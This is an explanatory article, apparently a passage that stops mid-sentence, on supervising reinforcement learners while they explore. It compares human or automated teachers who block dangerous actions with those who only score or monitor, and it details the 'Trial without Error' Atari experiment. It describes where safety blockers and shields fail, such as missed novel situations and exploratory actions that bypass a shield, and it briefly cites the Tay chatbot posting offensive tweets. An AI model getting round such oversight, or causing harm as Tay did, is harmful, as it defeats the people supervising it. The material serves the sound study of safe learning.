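# Supervising Reinforcement Learning While It Explores: Active Intervention and Passive Monitoring by Human Teachers and Automated Controllers

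## Why a learner that explores may need a teacher

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being given the correct answers. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring higher scores. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the method for problems such as chess, where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not.

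A program that learns this way has to try things before it knows what they do. A bad trial loses a game in chess, but on a robot it can break the machine or hurt someone nearby. One remedy is to have a person or automated controller, called the teacher, supervise the program, called the learner. Some teachers can change what the learner does before any harm happens, while others only observe, score or raise an alarm. Whether watching is enough depends a great deal on the kind of mistake the learner might make, and understanding why requires knowing roughly how the learning works.

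### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a small wheeled robot is learning to drive from one end of a table to the other. The table has a rail along its left side, but the right side is open, with a drop to a stone floor. At each step the robot can move a hand's width forward, back, left or right.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out the standard version. At time step $t$ the learner observes a state $S_t$, here the robot's position and speed, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, a single number, and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. A function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about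 the past that affects the future. Position alone would not be enough, because a parked robot and a rolling one at the same spot have different futures.

The learner tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching the far end and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A pile of books blocks the middle of the table, so the robot can go around it along the railed side in nine moves or along the open edge in six. At the start, the railed route is worth $0.9^8 \times 10$, or about 4.3, and the edge route is worth $0.9^5 \times 10$, or about 5.9. The reward is reasonable, but it favors the faster route, which runs beside the drop.

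A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The value of an action under a policy, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The learner keeps estimates of these values, $Q(s,a)$, and corrects them from experience. If it had the correct values for the best possible policy, it could act optimally by choosing the highest-valued action in every state.

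At the beginning, though, the estimates are worthless, and in the simplest methods they improve only for actions the learner has tried. So the learner has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse or that it knows nothing about. A common rule, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and the robot is travelling along the open edge, each move has a $0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{4}$, or 2.5%, chance of being a random "right". Over the six moves of one crossing, that makes about a 14% chance of driving off the table, even if the robot's estimates are already perfect. As Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out, the randomness in such rules can keep causing failures after the learning is over.

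A large negative reward for falling can teach the learner to avoid the edge, but only after it has fallen. García and Fernández (2015) make the general point in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

### Mistakes the learner can take back, and mistakes it can't

Most of the robot's mistakes, such as bumping into the books or wandering back towards the start, only lose it some time. The robot improves its estimates through these mistakes, so a teacher who prevented all of them would leave it with little to learn from. But driving off the edge is a catastrophic action, which means one that the teacher judges unacceptable even once.

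*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines catastrophe as irreparable harm, including fairly small disasters such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. The two definitions usually cover the same actions, but there are exceptions. For example, a scratch on the table is permanent but nobody minds it much, while most people would want the robot stopped from bruising a bystander's hand even the first time, although the bruise would heal.

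Whether a harm can be repaired depends as much on the setup as on the action. In the textbook exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the pole falls repeatedly, and someone stands it upright for the next attempt. Each fall ends only one episode, meaning one run of the task from a starting state to an end. The same is true when a robot falls off a table in a simulator, but a real robot that falls onto a stone floor may not get another episode. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. They also report Ryabko and Hutter's definition of a recoverable environment as one where the best policy remains achievable after any finite sequence of wrong actions. The simulated table meets this definition, unlike the real one.

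Much of learning theory implicitly assumes that a learner can recover from its mistakes. According to Plaut and colleagues, theorists of reinforcement learning typically suppose either that no action has irreversible effects or that a reset follows every episode. In simpler models of online learning, the assumption comes from how performance is measured. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that catastrophe is impossible in the standard model because it evaluates the learner and the best policy on the same states. After the robot falls, for example, the best policy is also evaluated from the floor, where it can do no better than the robot can, so the fall itself never counts as a loss.

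Averages mislead in a similar way. A robot with a 99% chance of surviving each step has only about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of surviving a hundred steps. For this reason, Plaut, Zhu and Russell multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up payoffs, and they require the total probability of catastrophe beyond the teacher's own to go to zero. A learner cannot meet this requirement by trial and error alone, since "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster", so it needs information from outside.

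Instead of having a teacher watch, one could train the robot in a simulator and put it on the real table only when it drives well. This is common and often the right choice. But simulators differ from the world, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that a sufficiently general learner will in any case meet situations in deployment that no laboratory contained.

One could also build caution into the learner. García and Fernández describe work by Moldovan and Abbeel that restricts the learner to policies from which it can return to its initial state with a chosen probability. This requires a usable model of where actions lead, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez regard this family of methods as limited to small problems with a finite list of states. Alternatively, the learner could decline to act when it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner with no teacher that can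 either abstain, for a guaranteed reward of 0, or commit to an action whose reward is at most 1 and has no lower limit. Always abstaining is safe but achieves nothing, and when every situation is far from anything the learner knows, it has no safe way to discover where committing would earn more than 0.

The case for a teacher is therefore strong when some mistakes are irreparable and a person or controller can supply the knowledge needed to avoid them, which the learner does not yet have. When a reset undoes every mistake, a teacher mostly saves time. A teacher can also be worth having without preventing every error. Plaut observes that human oversight can block irreparable errors while recoverable ones still occur.

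### One time step, and where a teacher can enter

Follow the robot through a single step. It has stopped in the last position before the drop.

1. It observes its state.
2. It proposes an action, either from its estimates or by a random draw. Suppose the proposed action is "right".
3. The motors receive a command. This is the executed action, and without a teacher it is the same as the proposed one.
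4. The environment returns a reward, say −100 for a fall, and a new state.
5. The learner updates its estimate. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what the learner has just experienced and what it had expected, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an old estimate of 0 and no future value after the fall, the estimate for "right" drops to −50, but only after the fall has broken the robot.

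A teacher can enter at four points. The earliest is before execution, between steps 2 and 3. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) places a person between the learner and the environment to accept each proposed action or substitute another. In its example, a grid with lava pits, when the learner proposes a step into the lava, the person sends no action to the environment. The learner stays on the same square and receives a reward of −200 or worse. Later writers often describe this setup as a separate layer. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats it as a filter on top of any standard learning algorithm that replaces an unsafe action with a default action or the closest safe one. The replacement may also be a whole backup policy that returns the robot to safety. In theory such a filter permits no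 violations, but the survey adds that it often needs knowledge the learner lacks, such as a model of how the robot moves, a list of safe states or an outside supervisor.

The second point at which a teacher can intervene is during the action. A real action takes time, even though the mathematics treats it as a single step. How long it takes depends on how the designer has divided the task, since an action can be a voltage sent to a motor or an instruction to drive to the far end of the table. A teacher has plenty of chances to interrupt the drive but almost none to interrupt the voltage. The teacher has to act by the point of no return, the last moment at which some available action still prevents the harm. If the robot rolls at 30 centimetres per second and its brakes slow it by one metre per second every second, it needs 4.5 centimetres to stop, so a teacher who can only brake has to do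 so at least that far from the edge. A teacher holding a hand below the table to catch the robot has a little longer.

A teacher who takes over late must also act from whatever situation the learner has created. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) raises this problem for a theoretical agent that hands control to a mentor policy when a specified bad event first occurs. The agent is too demanding for any computer to run. Its safety guarantees depend on the mentors never causing a bad event, and each mentor starts from a situation shaped by the past actions of other policies.

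The third point at which a teacher can intervene is the reward, which the teacher changes without changing the action. García and Fernández describe an interface by Thomaz and Breazeal that let a person give a reward between −1 and 1 at each step. They also describe a system by Vidal and colleagues in which a person punishes a robot by pressing a joystick button. Pressing the button also gives the person control of the robot, so that they can drive it to a suitable place before learning resumes. Changing the reward can make the learner less likely to approach the edge again, but it cannot prevent a fall that has already happened.

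The last point at which the teacher can act is after the episode. The teacher can go through the record, rewrite the reward function, move the starting position or end the training. All of this affects only the next crossing.

Abel and colleagues also count the state that the learner observes as a channel. In the extreme case, a person can use all the channels together to keep the learner inside a simulation until it seems ready for the real environment. Whichever channel the teacher uses, the learner may be unable to detect the intervention. In the lava example, the learner sees a large penalty and an unchanged position, but has no information about whether a person or the environment produced them.

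### What counts as a teacher

García and Fernández take their definition of teacher advising from VN and Ravindran. The teacher is any external entity that can give the control algorithm input that the learner could use to make decisions and change how it explores. This definition is broad enough to cover a suggested action, a list of actions to choose from, a sequence to replay and a reward. Because it is about input that the learner uses, it fits awkwardly with a teacher who only cuts the power to the wheels, although that also changes how the learner explores.

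The teacher may be a person or a simple controller, and García and Fernández stress that neither needs to be an expert in the task. In the table example, a few lines of code that forbid "right" beside the edge would be enough, even if that code couldn't get the robot past the books. They assume that the teacher shares the learner's goal, but not that the two have the same information. A person beside the table can see the whole edge but not the speed of each wheel, while the robot may measure its wheel speeds exactly but have a camera that doesn't show the edge. A teacher can therefore allow a dangerous action because only the learner's sensors showed the danger, or stop a harmless one because it couldn't see that the robot was already braking.

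García and Fernández's 2015 survey treats teacher advice as one branch of safe reinforcement learning, which they define as learning to maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter during learning or deployment. One large group of methods changes the objective, for instance by maximising the worst-case return, penalising variance or adding constraints, though García and Fernández object that constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. The other group keeps the objective and changes the exploration, guided either by a measure of risk or by outside knowledge. Outside knowledge can be given to the learner at the start, as in the winning entry of a 2009 helicopter-control competition, which began with copies of error-free teacher policies. It can also come from demonstrations, from which the learner derives a policy offline.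 Both help at the start, but neither covers states that nobody prepared the learner for. Teacher advice is meant to help in those states, because the teacher is still available while the learner explores. The learner can ask for advice or the teacher can step in, and the survey classifies the methods mainly by which of them starts the exchange.

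## What makes supervision active or passive

Whether supervision is active or passive depends on whether the learner or the teacher starts the teacher's involvement, and on whether the teacher's judgement of an action changes that action before it does harm. Who starts the exchange does not determine whether the teacher can prevent harm. For example, someone who sees a robot drive off the table and gives it a score of −1 has acted without being asked, but the robot still falls.

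In active intervention, the teacher watches without being asked and can change the learner's action before it causes harm. In passive monitoring, the teacher also watches, but it only records or scores what the learner does or raises an alarm, and the learner's proposed action goes ahead. Help on request starts passively, because the teacher waits for the learner to ask, but the teacher's answer may still replace a dangerous action in time.

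Harm here means the harm that this particular action would do. Nearly all feedback can prevent later harm by making the learner less likely to repeat a mistake, so without this limit a penalty for one fall would count as active intervention against the next. The teacher also doesn't have to use its power at every step. Someone who keeps a hand on the brake throughout a robot's crossing is supervising it actively, even if they never need to brake.

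### Four uses of "passive"

Researchers use "passive" in different ways. Some apply it to teachers who contribute outside the live run, for instance by recording demonstrations beforehand or saying which of two recorded runs they prefer. García and Fernández describe a system by Judah and colleagues in which the teacher scrolls back and forth through a recorded run and marks actions as good or bad, so nobody has to be present while the learner acts. Preferences also suit tasks that people can judge but not perform. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a six-legged robot, which a person could not move by choosing the exact torque at each joint.

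Supervision can also be called passive when the teacher helps only on request. *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* formalizes this arrangement by adding an action that lets the learner query the teacher in any state, at a fixed cost. The robot on the table would then have five actions, its four moves and "ask". The teacher would give no help until the robot chose "ask", even if it could see the edge clearly.

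A teacher who watches the live run without changing it is passive in a third sense, which is what "passive monitoring" means here. The teacher may be a program that logs the robot's speed or a person who scores its moves. In Knox, Fasel and Stone's TAMER framework, a person trains a learner by giving it simple numerical scores while watching it perform the task.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call a person passive when an automatic system does the work and the person only observes it. Someone in the driver's seat of a self-driving car may be passive for hours, even though she is there to intervene and can take the wheel at any moment. She has the same authority as an active teacher, but the worry is that she may not be paying attention when she needs to use it.

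A supervisor can be passive in one sense and active in the other, as an experiment by Rosenstein and Barto (2002) shows in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*. A person used a mouse to guide a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a slot. At first the arm depended entirely on the person, but after five to ten trials the learner had gathered enough information to propose movements, which the screen displayed as short bars. In one trial the bars showed the gripper heading for the middle slot, when the target was the upper one. The learner could not observe which slot was the target, so the operator nudged the arm upwards and then let the learner finish. Rosenstein and Barto wanted to relieve the fatigue that hampers remote operators, and short stretches of autonomous movement did leave the operator with less to do. This made the operator more passive in the human-factors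 sense, even though the nudge was an active intervention.

Peng and colleagues distinguish passive from active human involvement in training learners for simulated driving and other tasks. In passive involvement, people "do not provide real-time feedback and intervention during data collection". They may, for example, give advice when the robot requests it or state preferences between recorded runs. In active involvement, people step in and demonstrate while the learner is acting. A poster by Peng and colleagues illustrates passive involvement with a learner saying "Feel bad, could you help me?" and active involvement with a person saying "Bad action, I will help you!"

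The paper does not draw the line between active and passive consistently. When Peng and colleagues review earlier work, they list preferences separately and count any direct feedback during training as passive involvement, including labels that mark actions as right or wrong. This groups help on request with scoring, although only help on request can keep the robot on the table. They also argue that passive methods leave "unbounded risks" in tasks such as driving. That is fair for a method that ranks attempts after any crash has already happened, but with help on request, the risk depends on whether the learner recognises the danger and asks in time.

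### Learners that ask and teachers that step in

García and Fernández distinguish learners that ask for help, teachers that step in, and remaining approaches in which neither clearly leads. They place Clouse's 1997 work in the first group, since its learner requested help either at a set rate or when it could not tell its actions apart. When the teacher steps in instead, the learner does not have to recognise trouble itself. This is a considerable advantage, because a robot that has never encountered a drop may be confident about driving towards one.

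In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) developed one of the earliest systems of this kind. As García and Fernández describe it, a person monitors the learner through a simple interface and, whenever it seems necessary, supplies an action, which the system treats as correct for that state. Otherwise, the learner follows its own policy.

An automated controller can do the same. Rosenstein and Barto report that Benbrahim and Franklin trained controllers in advance to act as "guardians" for a two-legged robot. The guardians modified another program's commands to the robot's joints whenever those commands violated a constraint on safety or performance.

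A teacher can offer advice unasked without controlling the learner's next action. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch the learner and offer suggestions at any time in a simple programming language, either as if-then rules or as instructions that covered several steps. For a learner moving on a table, a suitable rule might be "if the edge is within ten centimetres, move left". Maclin and Shavlik inserted the advice directly into the learner's utility function, which estimates how good each action is, and later experience then refined it. Good advice raised the expected reward at whatever stage of training the observer gave it. But the advice changed the learner's estimates without dictating its action, and later experience could also weaken a warning. Advice of this kind therefore protects less against a catastrophic action than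 directly replacing the action does.

Thomaz and Breazeal's interface let a person send both rewards and advice. According to García and Fernández, the learner paused for 1.5 seconds at the start of each round so that the person could send a message. If one arrived, the learner chose at random among the actions it suggested. The learner paused whether or not it needed help, and the person decided whether to step in, so this was not help on request.

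*Learning on Real Robots from Experience and Simple User feedback* (Quintía, Iglesias and colleagues, 2013) describes the joystick system that García and Fernández list under the name Vidal. An observer controls the robot's reward, so no one has to write a reward function in advance. The punishment button also gives the observer control of the robot, so whether the supervision is active or passive depends on when the observer presses it. If the robot is still approaching a wall, the observer can steer it away, but after a collision the observer can only punish the robot and move it somewhere better.

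García and Fernández have two complaints about the systems in which the teacher steps in. The teacher acts when it feels that it should, with no metric or rule for the best moment, and constant watching may take too much time or money. Peng and colleagues do at least give the decision a formal place. The learner proposes an action $a_n$ in state $s$, and an intervention function $I(s,a_n)$ takes the value 1 if the person takes over and 0 otherwise. If $a_h$ is the person's action, the executed action is

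$$a = \begin{cases} a_n & \text{if } I(s,a_n)=0 \\ a_h & \text{if } I(s,a_n)=1 \end{cases}$$

The person takes over by holding down a button. The system records both the person's and the learner's actions for later training but sends only the person's to the environment. The function $I$ represents the person's judgement but not the reasons for it. Peng and colleagues report only that most interventions happen near an accident or when the learner is performing poorly.

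The formula also applies only if the person can judge a proposed action before the car carries it out. A passenger notices a bad steering command only when the car begins to turn, unless the interface displays the command first, as the bars did for Rosenstein and Barto's operator.

In some arrangements, neither side starts the exchange of control. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier method, DAgger, in which a weighted random draw determines whether the learner or an expert has control. They consider this unrealistic when the expert is a real person. It also gives no particular protection at the edge of the table, because the draw does not depend on the robot's position.

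### Sharing control of one action

A takeover gives the whole action to one side, but a teacher and a learner can also share it. Rosenstein and Barto (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, distinguish three routes by which a supervisor can influence a learner. It can add to the reward, give hints about which actions to explore, or send commands directly to the environment. Only direct commands let the supervisor override a bad action. Rosenstein and Barto blend those commands with the learner's:

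$$a = k\,a_E + (1-k)\,a_T$$

Here $a$ is the executed action and $a_T$ is the teacher's action (Rosenstein and Barto write $a_S$, for "supervisor"). The learner's proposal, $a_E$, is the action its policy currently prefers plus random noise for exploration. The learner's share of control, $k$, is between 0 and 1, and Rosenstein and Barto call it the learner's autonomy. The value of $k$ can vary by state, so a learner may have full control in the middle of the table and none at the edge.

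Suppose the robot can roll sideways at any speed, with speeds towards the drop counted as positive. The learner's policy gives 18 centimetres per second and the noise adds 2, so $a_E = 20$. The teacher wants the robot to back away at 10 centimetres per second, so $a_T = -10$.

- With $k = 1$, the executed action is $1 \times 20 + 0 \times (-10) = 20$. The learner has full control, and the teacher's command has no effect.
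- With $k = 0.5$, it is $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 5$. The robot slows down but keeps rolling towards the drop.
- With $k = 0$, it is $0 \times 20 + 1 \times (-10) = -10$. The teacher has full control, and the robot backs away.

In this example the robot retreats only if $k$ is below one third. Giving the teacher half the control delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. An average can even be worse than either proposal. If the learner steers left around the pile of books and the teacher steers right, an even blend sends the robot straight into the books.

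Some actions, such as moving one square left or right, cannot be averaged. For policies that choose at random, Rosenstein and Barto treat $k$ as the probability of executing the learner's action instead of the teacher's. With $k = 0.5$, a learner's proposal to drive off the table is executed half the time. The blend is therefore active intervention only if $k$ falls far enough when there is danger. Peng and colleagues' takeover is the special case in which $k$ is always 1 or 0.

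The formula does not determine who sets $k$, and Rosenstein and Barto consider three possibilities. The learner can ask for help by lowering $k$ when it is unsure, or the teacher can step in by setting $k$ to 0 when it loses confidence in the learner. A third party can also set $k$, as when a human operator switches a robot between the learner and an automatic controller. García and Fernández place the method in their remaining group because $k$ can be used either to ask for help or to step in.

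In their experiments with robot arms, Rosenstein and Barto set $k$ from a count of past visits. The teacher, a simple controller that moved the arm straight to its goal, began with full control. $k$ then rose towards 1 in parts of the state space that the learner kept revisiting and gradually decayed in parts it rarely visited. This protects the learner in unfamiliar states, but familiarity is a poor measure of safety. A robot that had crossed many times along the open edge would have full control there, even though one random move could destroy it.

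With the teacher in charge at the start, the arm reached its goal on the first trial, and learning then reduced the effort of the movement. In simulation, total effort fell from 258 newton-metre-seconds to about 229 after 5,000 trials. On a real arm with seven joints, it fell by about 20% in 120 trials, averaged over five runs. However, the real arm did worse during its first 10 to 20 trials. The learner's initial commands were close to zero and its share of control rose quickly, so blending weakened the teacher's commands while the arm was lifting its own weight. The arm only moved slowly and wasted effort, but weakening a command to brake or turn would have been more serious.

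### Cases near the line

A penalty after a fall is passive monitoring, even if the person who gives it has watched the whole crossing. A penalty for getting too close to the edge comes before the fall but may not prevent it. Suppose the robot moves right into the last square before the drop, and the teacher immediately gives it −1. In the simple form of Q-learning, this lowers the estimate for moving right from the previous square but doesn't change the estimates for its current square, so the robot is just as likely to move right again and fall. A learner that generalises between neighbouring squares may respond sooner, but the teacher can't count on it.

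An alarm that nobody has to answer is also monitoring. It becomes part of active supervision when somebody has the duty, the means and enough time to respond. Suppose the robot is rolling at 30 centimetres per second and needs 4.5 centimetres to stop. If the alarm sounds 10 centimetres from the edge, a person has only about 0.18 seconds to hear it and press a button. A controller wired directly to the brakes could stop the robot in time with the same sensor and threshold.

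An emergency stop is active intervention even though it offers no better way to do the task. Peng and colleagues count ending the episode in a near-accident as active involvement. In a simulator, ending the episode also ends the danger, but a real car keeps rolling after the training program stops unless something applies the brakes. Stopping must also be safe. For a small robot on a table, stopping is a good replacement for almost any action, but a helicopter will crash if its motors stop in mid-air.

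A reset between episodes can at best repair harm that has already happened. Starting the robot near the rail makes a fall less likely on the next crossing, but it cannot stop a bad move once that crossing begins. If the teacher instead lifted the robot off the table just before it reached the edge, that would interrupt the action itself.

Demonstrations are harder to classify when the teacher decides whether to give one based on the learner's performance. García and Fernández describe a method in which the teacher demonstrates an episode if the learner's return was too low. The method comes from *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011), but in that paper's main algorithm the teacher decides before the episode. The learner reports the return it expects, and the teacher compares this with the return of its own policy. If the teacher's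 policy has a return of 10 and a shortfall of up to 2 is acceptable, then in the simplest setting the teacher demonstrates when the learner reports less than 9, halfway through the acceptable range. The learner then runs the episode alone. In a variant without reports, the teacher watches many episodes, estimates the learner's average return and then decides whether to demonstrate.

In the main algorithm, the learner reports to the teacher before every episode but doesn't ask for anything, and the teacher decides whether to give a demonstration. A demonstration can save a great deal of exploration. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with $n$ switches, which a teacher can open in one demonstration but a learner might need $2^n$ attempts to open, or 1,024 attempts for ten switches.

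They also tested the method on a hunting game in which the teacher could shoot a monster efficiently but ignored berries that were worth points. The learner's estimates of its future score started high, and it discovered the berries by itself. The estimates then fell because they accounted only for berries, and the teacher began to demonstrate hunting. Eventually the learner both hunted and collected berries, and so surpassed its teacher.

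These demonstrations improved later behaviour but could not stop a dangerous move during the learner's own run. The method also has the teacher "stand back" when the learner is over-confident, so that the learner learns from its mistakes. This saves the teacher effort when mistakes do little harm, but some mistakes are serious. On the table, a cautious teacher that drives along the rail has an expected return of about 4.3. A robot that has never fallen estimates a return of about 5.9 for the route beside the drop and reports that figure. Because it is higher than the teacher's own, the teacher gives no demonstration, and the robot sets off along the edge.

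## The argument for blocking dangerous actions, and an experiment that tests it

Sooner or later, the robot that set off along the open edge will make the random move that sends it over. A teacher who can block that move saves the robot, while a teacher who can only penalise it has to wait until the robot has fallen. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used this difference to argue that a person should stand between the learner and its environment and stop the worst actions. Their argument has five premises:

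1. Some of the actions that a learner tries while exploring do unacceptable harm.
2. A learner with no prior knowledge has to try such an action, or one like it, before it can learn to avoid it.
3. A penalty therefore comes too late.
4. The teacher can recognise the danger in time.
5. The teacher has something safe to put in the action's place.

The first three premises explain why scoring the learner isn't enough, and the last two are about whether blocking would work. Someone could accept the first three and still have no remedy. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans's slides on a draft of the same study, gives the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, where blocking the next action may achieve nothing.

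The rule for stepping in determines whether the teacher can act in time, and the task determines whether a safe replacement exists. But the teacher doesn't have to be good at the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recovery policies, which take over in risky situations, especially where it is easier to tell safe from unsafe than to recognise the best way to act.

### Could the learner avoid the harm without a teacher?

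The first premise is hard to deny for a car. Saunders and colleagues accept that a car may drive too slowly while it is learning, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even on its first day. The harm need not be physical. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down, and think people watching its output in real time could have prevented this.

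One objection is that the agent can take the harmful actions in a simulator, where they hurt nobody. Saunders and colleagues reply that the most dangerous tasks tend to involve people, who are the hardest thing to simulate. A simulated pedestrian would have to change her behaviour in response to the car, as a real one does. This reply seems right for cars and chatbots, but it is weak for the robot on the table, where a simulator only needs to model the wheels, the books and the edge accurately.

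Another objection is that some harm is acceptable. Researchers often have the learner maximise its return while keeping its expected cost below a limit, called a budget. This is sensible when the harm is a scratched table. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a limit on the average still permits rare catastrophes in individual runs. If the budget allows one fall in a thousand crossings, a robot that destroys itself on the first crossing may still have been within the budget.

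The second premise is more controversial. Saunders and colleagues apply it to model-free learners, which estimate how good each action is without learning where the action leads. A learner with a model of the world could predict a harm it has never experienced. They point out that chemists avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. Similarly, a robot could learn how far it rolls after each push on the railed side of the table and work out that the same push near the edge would send it over, though somebody would still have to tell it that falling is bad.

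However, the learner needs a way to get the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. The learner estimates these probabilities by acting, and a program called a shield uses the estimates to block actions that seem too risky. A cautious shield can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one the learner has hardly tried, so it may block both and keep the learner from finding out that the second is harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner's random exploratory actions, taken on 5% of steps, bypass the shield. This improves the model but allows some violations during training.

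Other methods learn a model more safely because they start with prior knowledge. According to Oh and colleagues, they generally need a rough model of the system, an initial set of safe states and a backup controller, and they guarantee safety only with high probability. The second premise is about learners without prior knowledge, so these methods don't refute it, but they do show what a learner needs for it not to apply.

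The learner could also start with a safe policy copied from human demonstrations. Saunders and colleagues expect such a policy to be much safer than a random one, and they suggest combining it with human intervention. However, any difference between the learned policy and the demonstrator's behaviour can produce an unsafe action, and later reinforcement learning can introduce dangerous behaviour absent from the demonstrations. For instance, if the demonstrator always stayed ten centimetres from the edge, the robot has no example of what to do two centimetres from it.

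### Could a larger penalty do the job?

The third premise is obviously true of the first catastrophe. A natural reply is to accept the first one and make the penalty so large that there are no more. Evans grants that feedback after the fact could limit catastrophes to a finite number, although it doesn't give full safety. He adds that it works for fast tasks and lets a person label events in batches and play them backwards to find a subtle cause. Such feedback may be good enough when the harm is bearable.

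It is less clear that a large penalty stops the later falls. *VAM* (2026), a study of exploration that uses chess as its test case, gives the learner its ordinary reward for a permitted action and a fixed penalty for any other. With a finite penalty, the rule is a soft constraint. The best policy's probability of choosing a forbidden action becomes exactly zero only in the limit, as the penalty grows to infinity. Even that result applies only to the best policy, which a learner that is still exploring hasn't found yet. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that a learner may still select heavily penalised actions while it explores or when conditions change.

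Discounting weakens a penalty further when the fatal choice comes long before the harm. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 1,000 that arrives fifty steps later counts for only about 5 when the agent chooses ($0.9^{50} \times 1000 \approx 5.2$). A bonus of 10 for taking the dangerous road would outweigh it.

A penalty might still work. If it were larger than anything the learner could gain, and the learner reliably remembered it, catastrophes might quickly become rare and then stop. Saunders and colleagues tested whether this happens.

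### Three Atari games

Their experiment used Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner, with learning algorithms that were standard in 2017. Losing a life in a video game does no real harm, so they chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. The program could avoid each one by changing course just before it happened, which made the fourth premise true by design. They left out outcomes like losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

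| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The learner's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" |
| Space Invaders | The learner shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing |
| Road Runner | The learner loses a life on the first level | Another choice by the learner |

For the first 4.5 hours, one of two researchers from the team watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher sent a safe one to the game instead and replaced the reward with a penalty. The system recorded each screen, the proposed action, and whether the researcher had blocked it.

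The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network classifier, which they called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker used the screen and the proposed action to compute a score, and blocked the action if the score was above a threshold. They chose the threshold to avoid missing dangerous actions, even if that meant more false alarms. The Blocker then took over from the person for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

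In Road Runner, each time the Blocker blocked an action, the learner received a penalty and had to choose again. The Blocker never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so the learner always had at least one action left.

A second group of learners began under the same human supervision, but afterwards the system penalised catastrophic actions without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty higher than the best total score a learner could reach in an episode, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so no other rewards in the episode could make up for a catastrophe. They couldn't do this in Space Invaders because their algorithm turned every reward into +1 or −1. A third group had no supervision at all.

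The unsupervised learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths in a million frames. The classifier missed some dangerous situations that looked unlike its training data.

The penalised learners did far better than the unsupervised ones, but their rate of catastrophes did not seem to be heading for zero in any of the games. The large penalty therefore led the learners to avoid most catastrophes, but it did not meet the experiment's standard.

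Saunders and colleagues found no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, even though it meant the learner's actions no longer always had their usual effects. The blocked learners improved faster than the penalised ones and scored much better overall. The scores deserve less weight than the results on catastrophes, though.

In the draft that Evans presented, blocked and penalised learners mastered Pong equally fast. The blocked learner finished with a slightly lower score because the Blocker sometimes stopped safe moves, but the penalised learner caused hundreds of catastrophes during training.

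The Pong classifier also worked on learners it hadn't seen. Saunders and colleagues applied it to learners with different networks, to one with a different learning algorithm, and to one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The classifier blocked every catastrophe and still let the learners master the game. This makes the human labour easier to justify, since one period of watching can protect many learners in the same environment.

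### Why the penalised learner did not stop

In Pong, the learner kept incurring the penalty, even though it had experienced it repeatedly and the penalty was larger than anything it could gain. Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations. The learner's policy was random, so it might occasionally have picked a terrible action by chance. Or it might have forgotten what it had learned.

To find out, they took a learner that was under the Blocker's protection and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe. Without the Blocker, each attempt would have been a real one. They then removed the randomness, by making the learner always take its preferred action, and separately switched off further learning. The results, in attempted catastrophes per episode, were:

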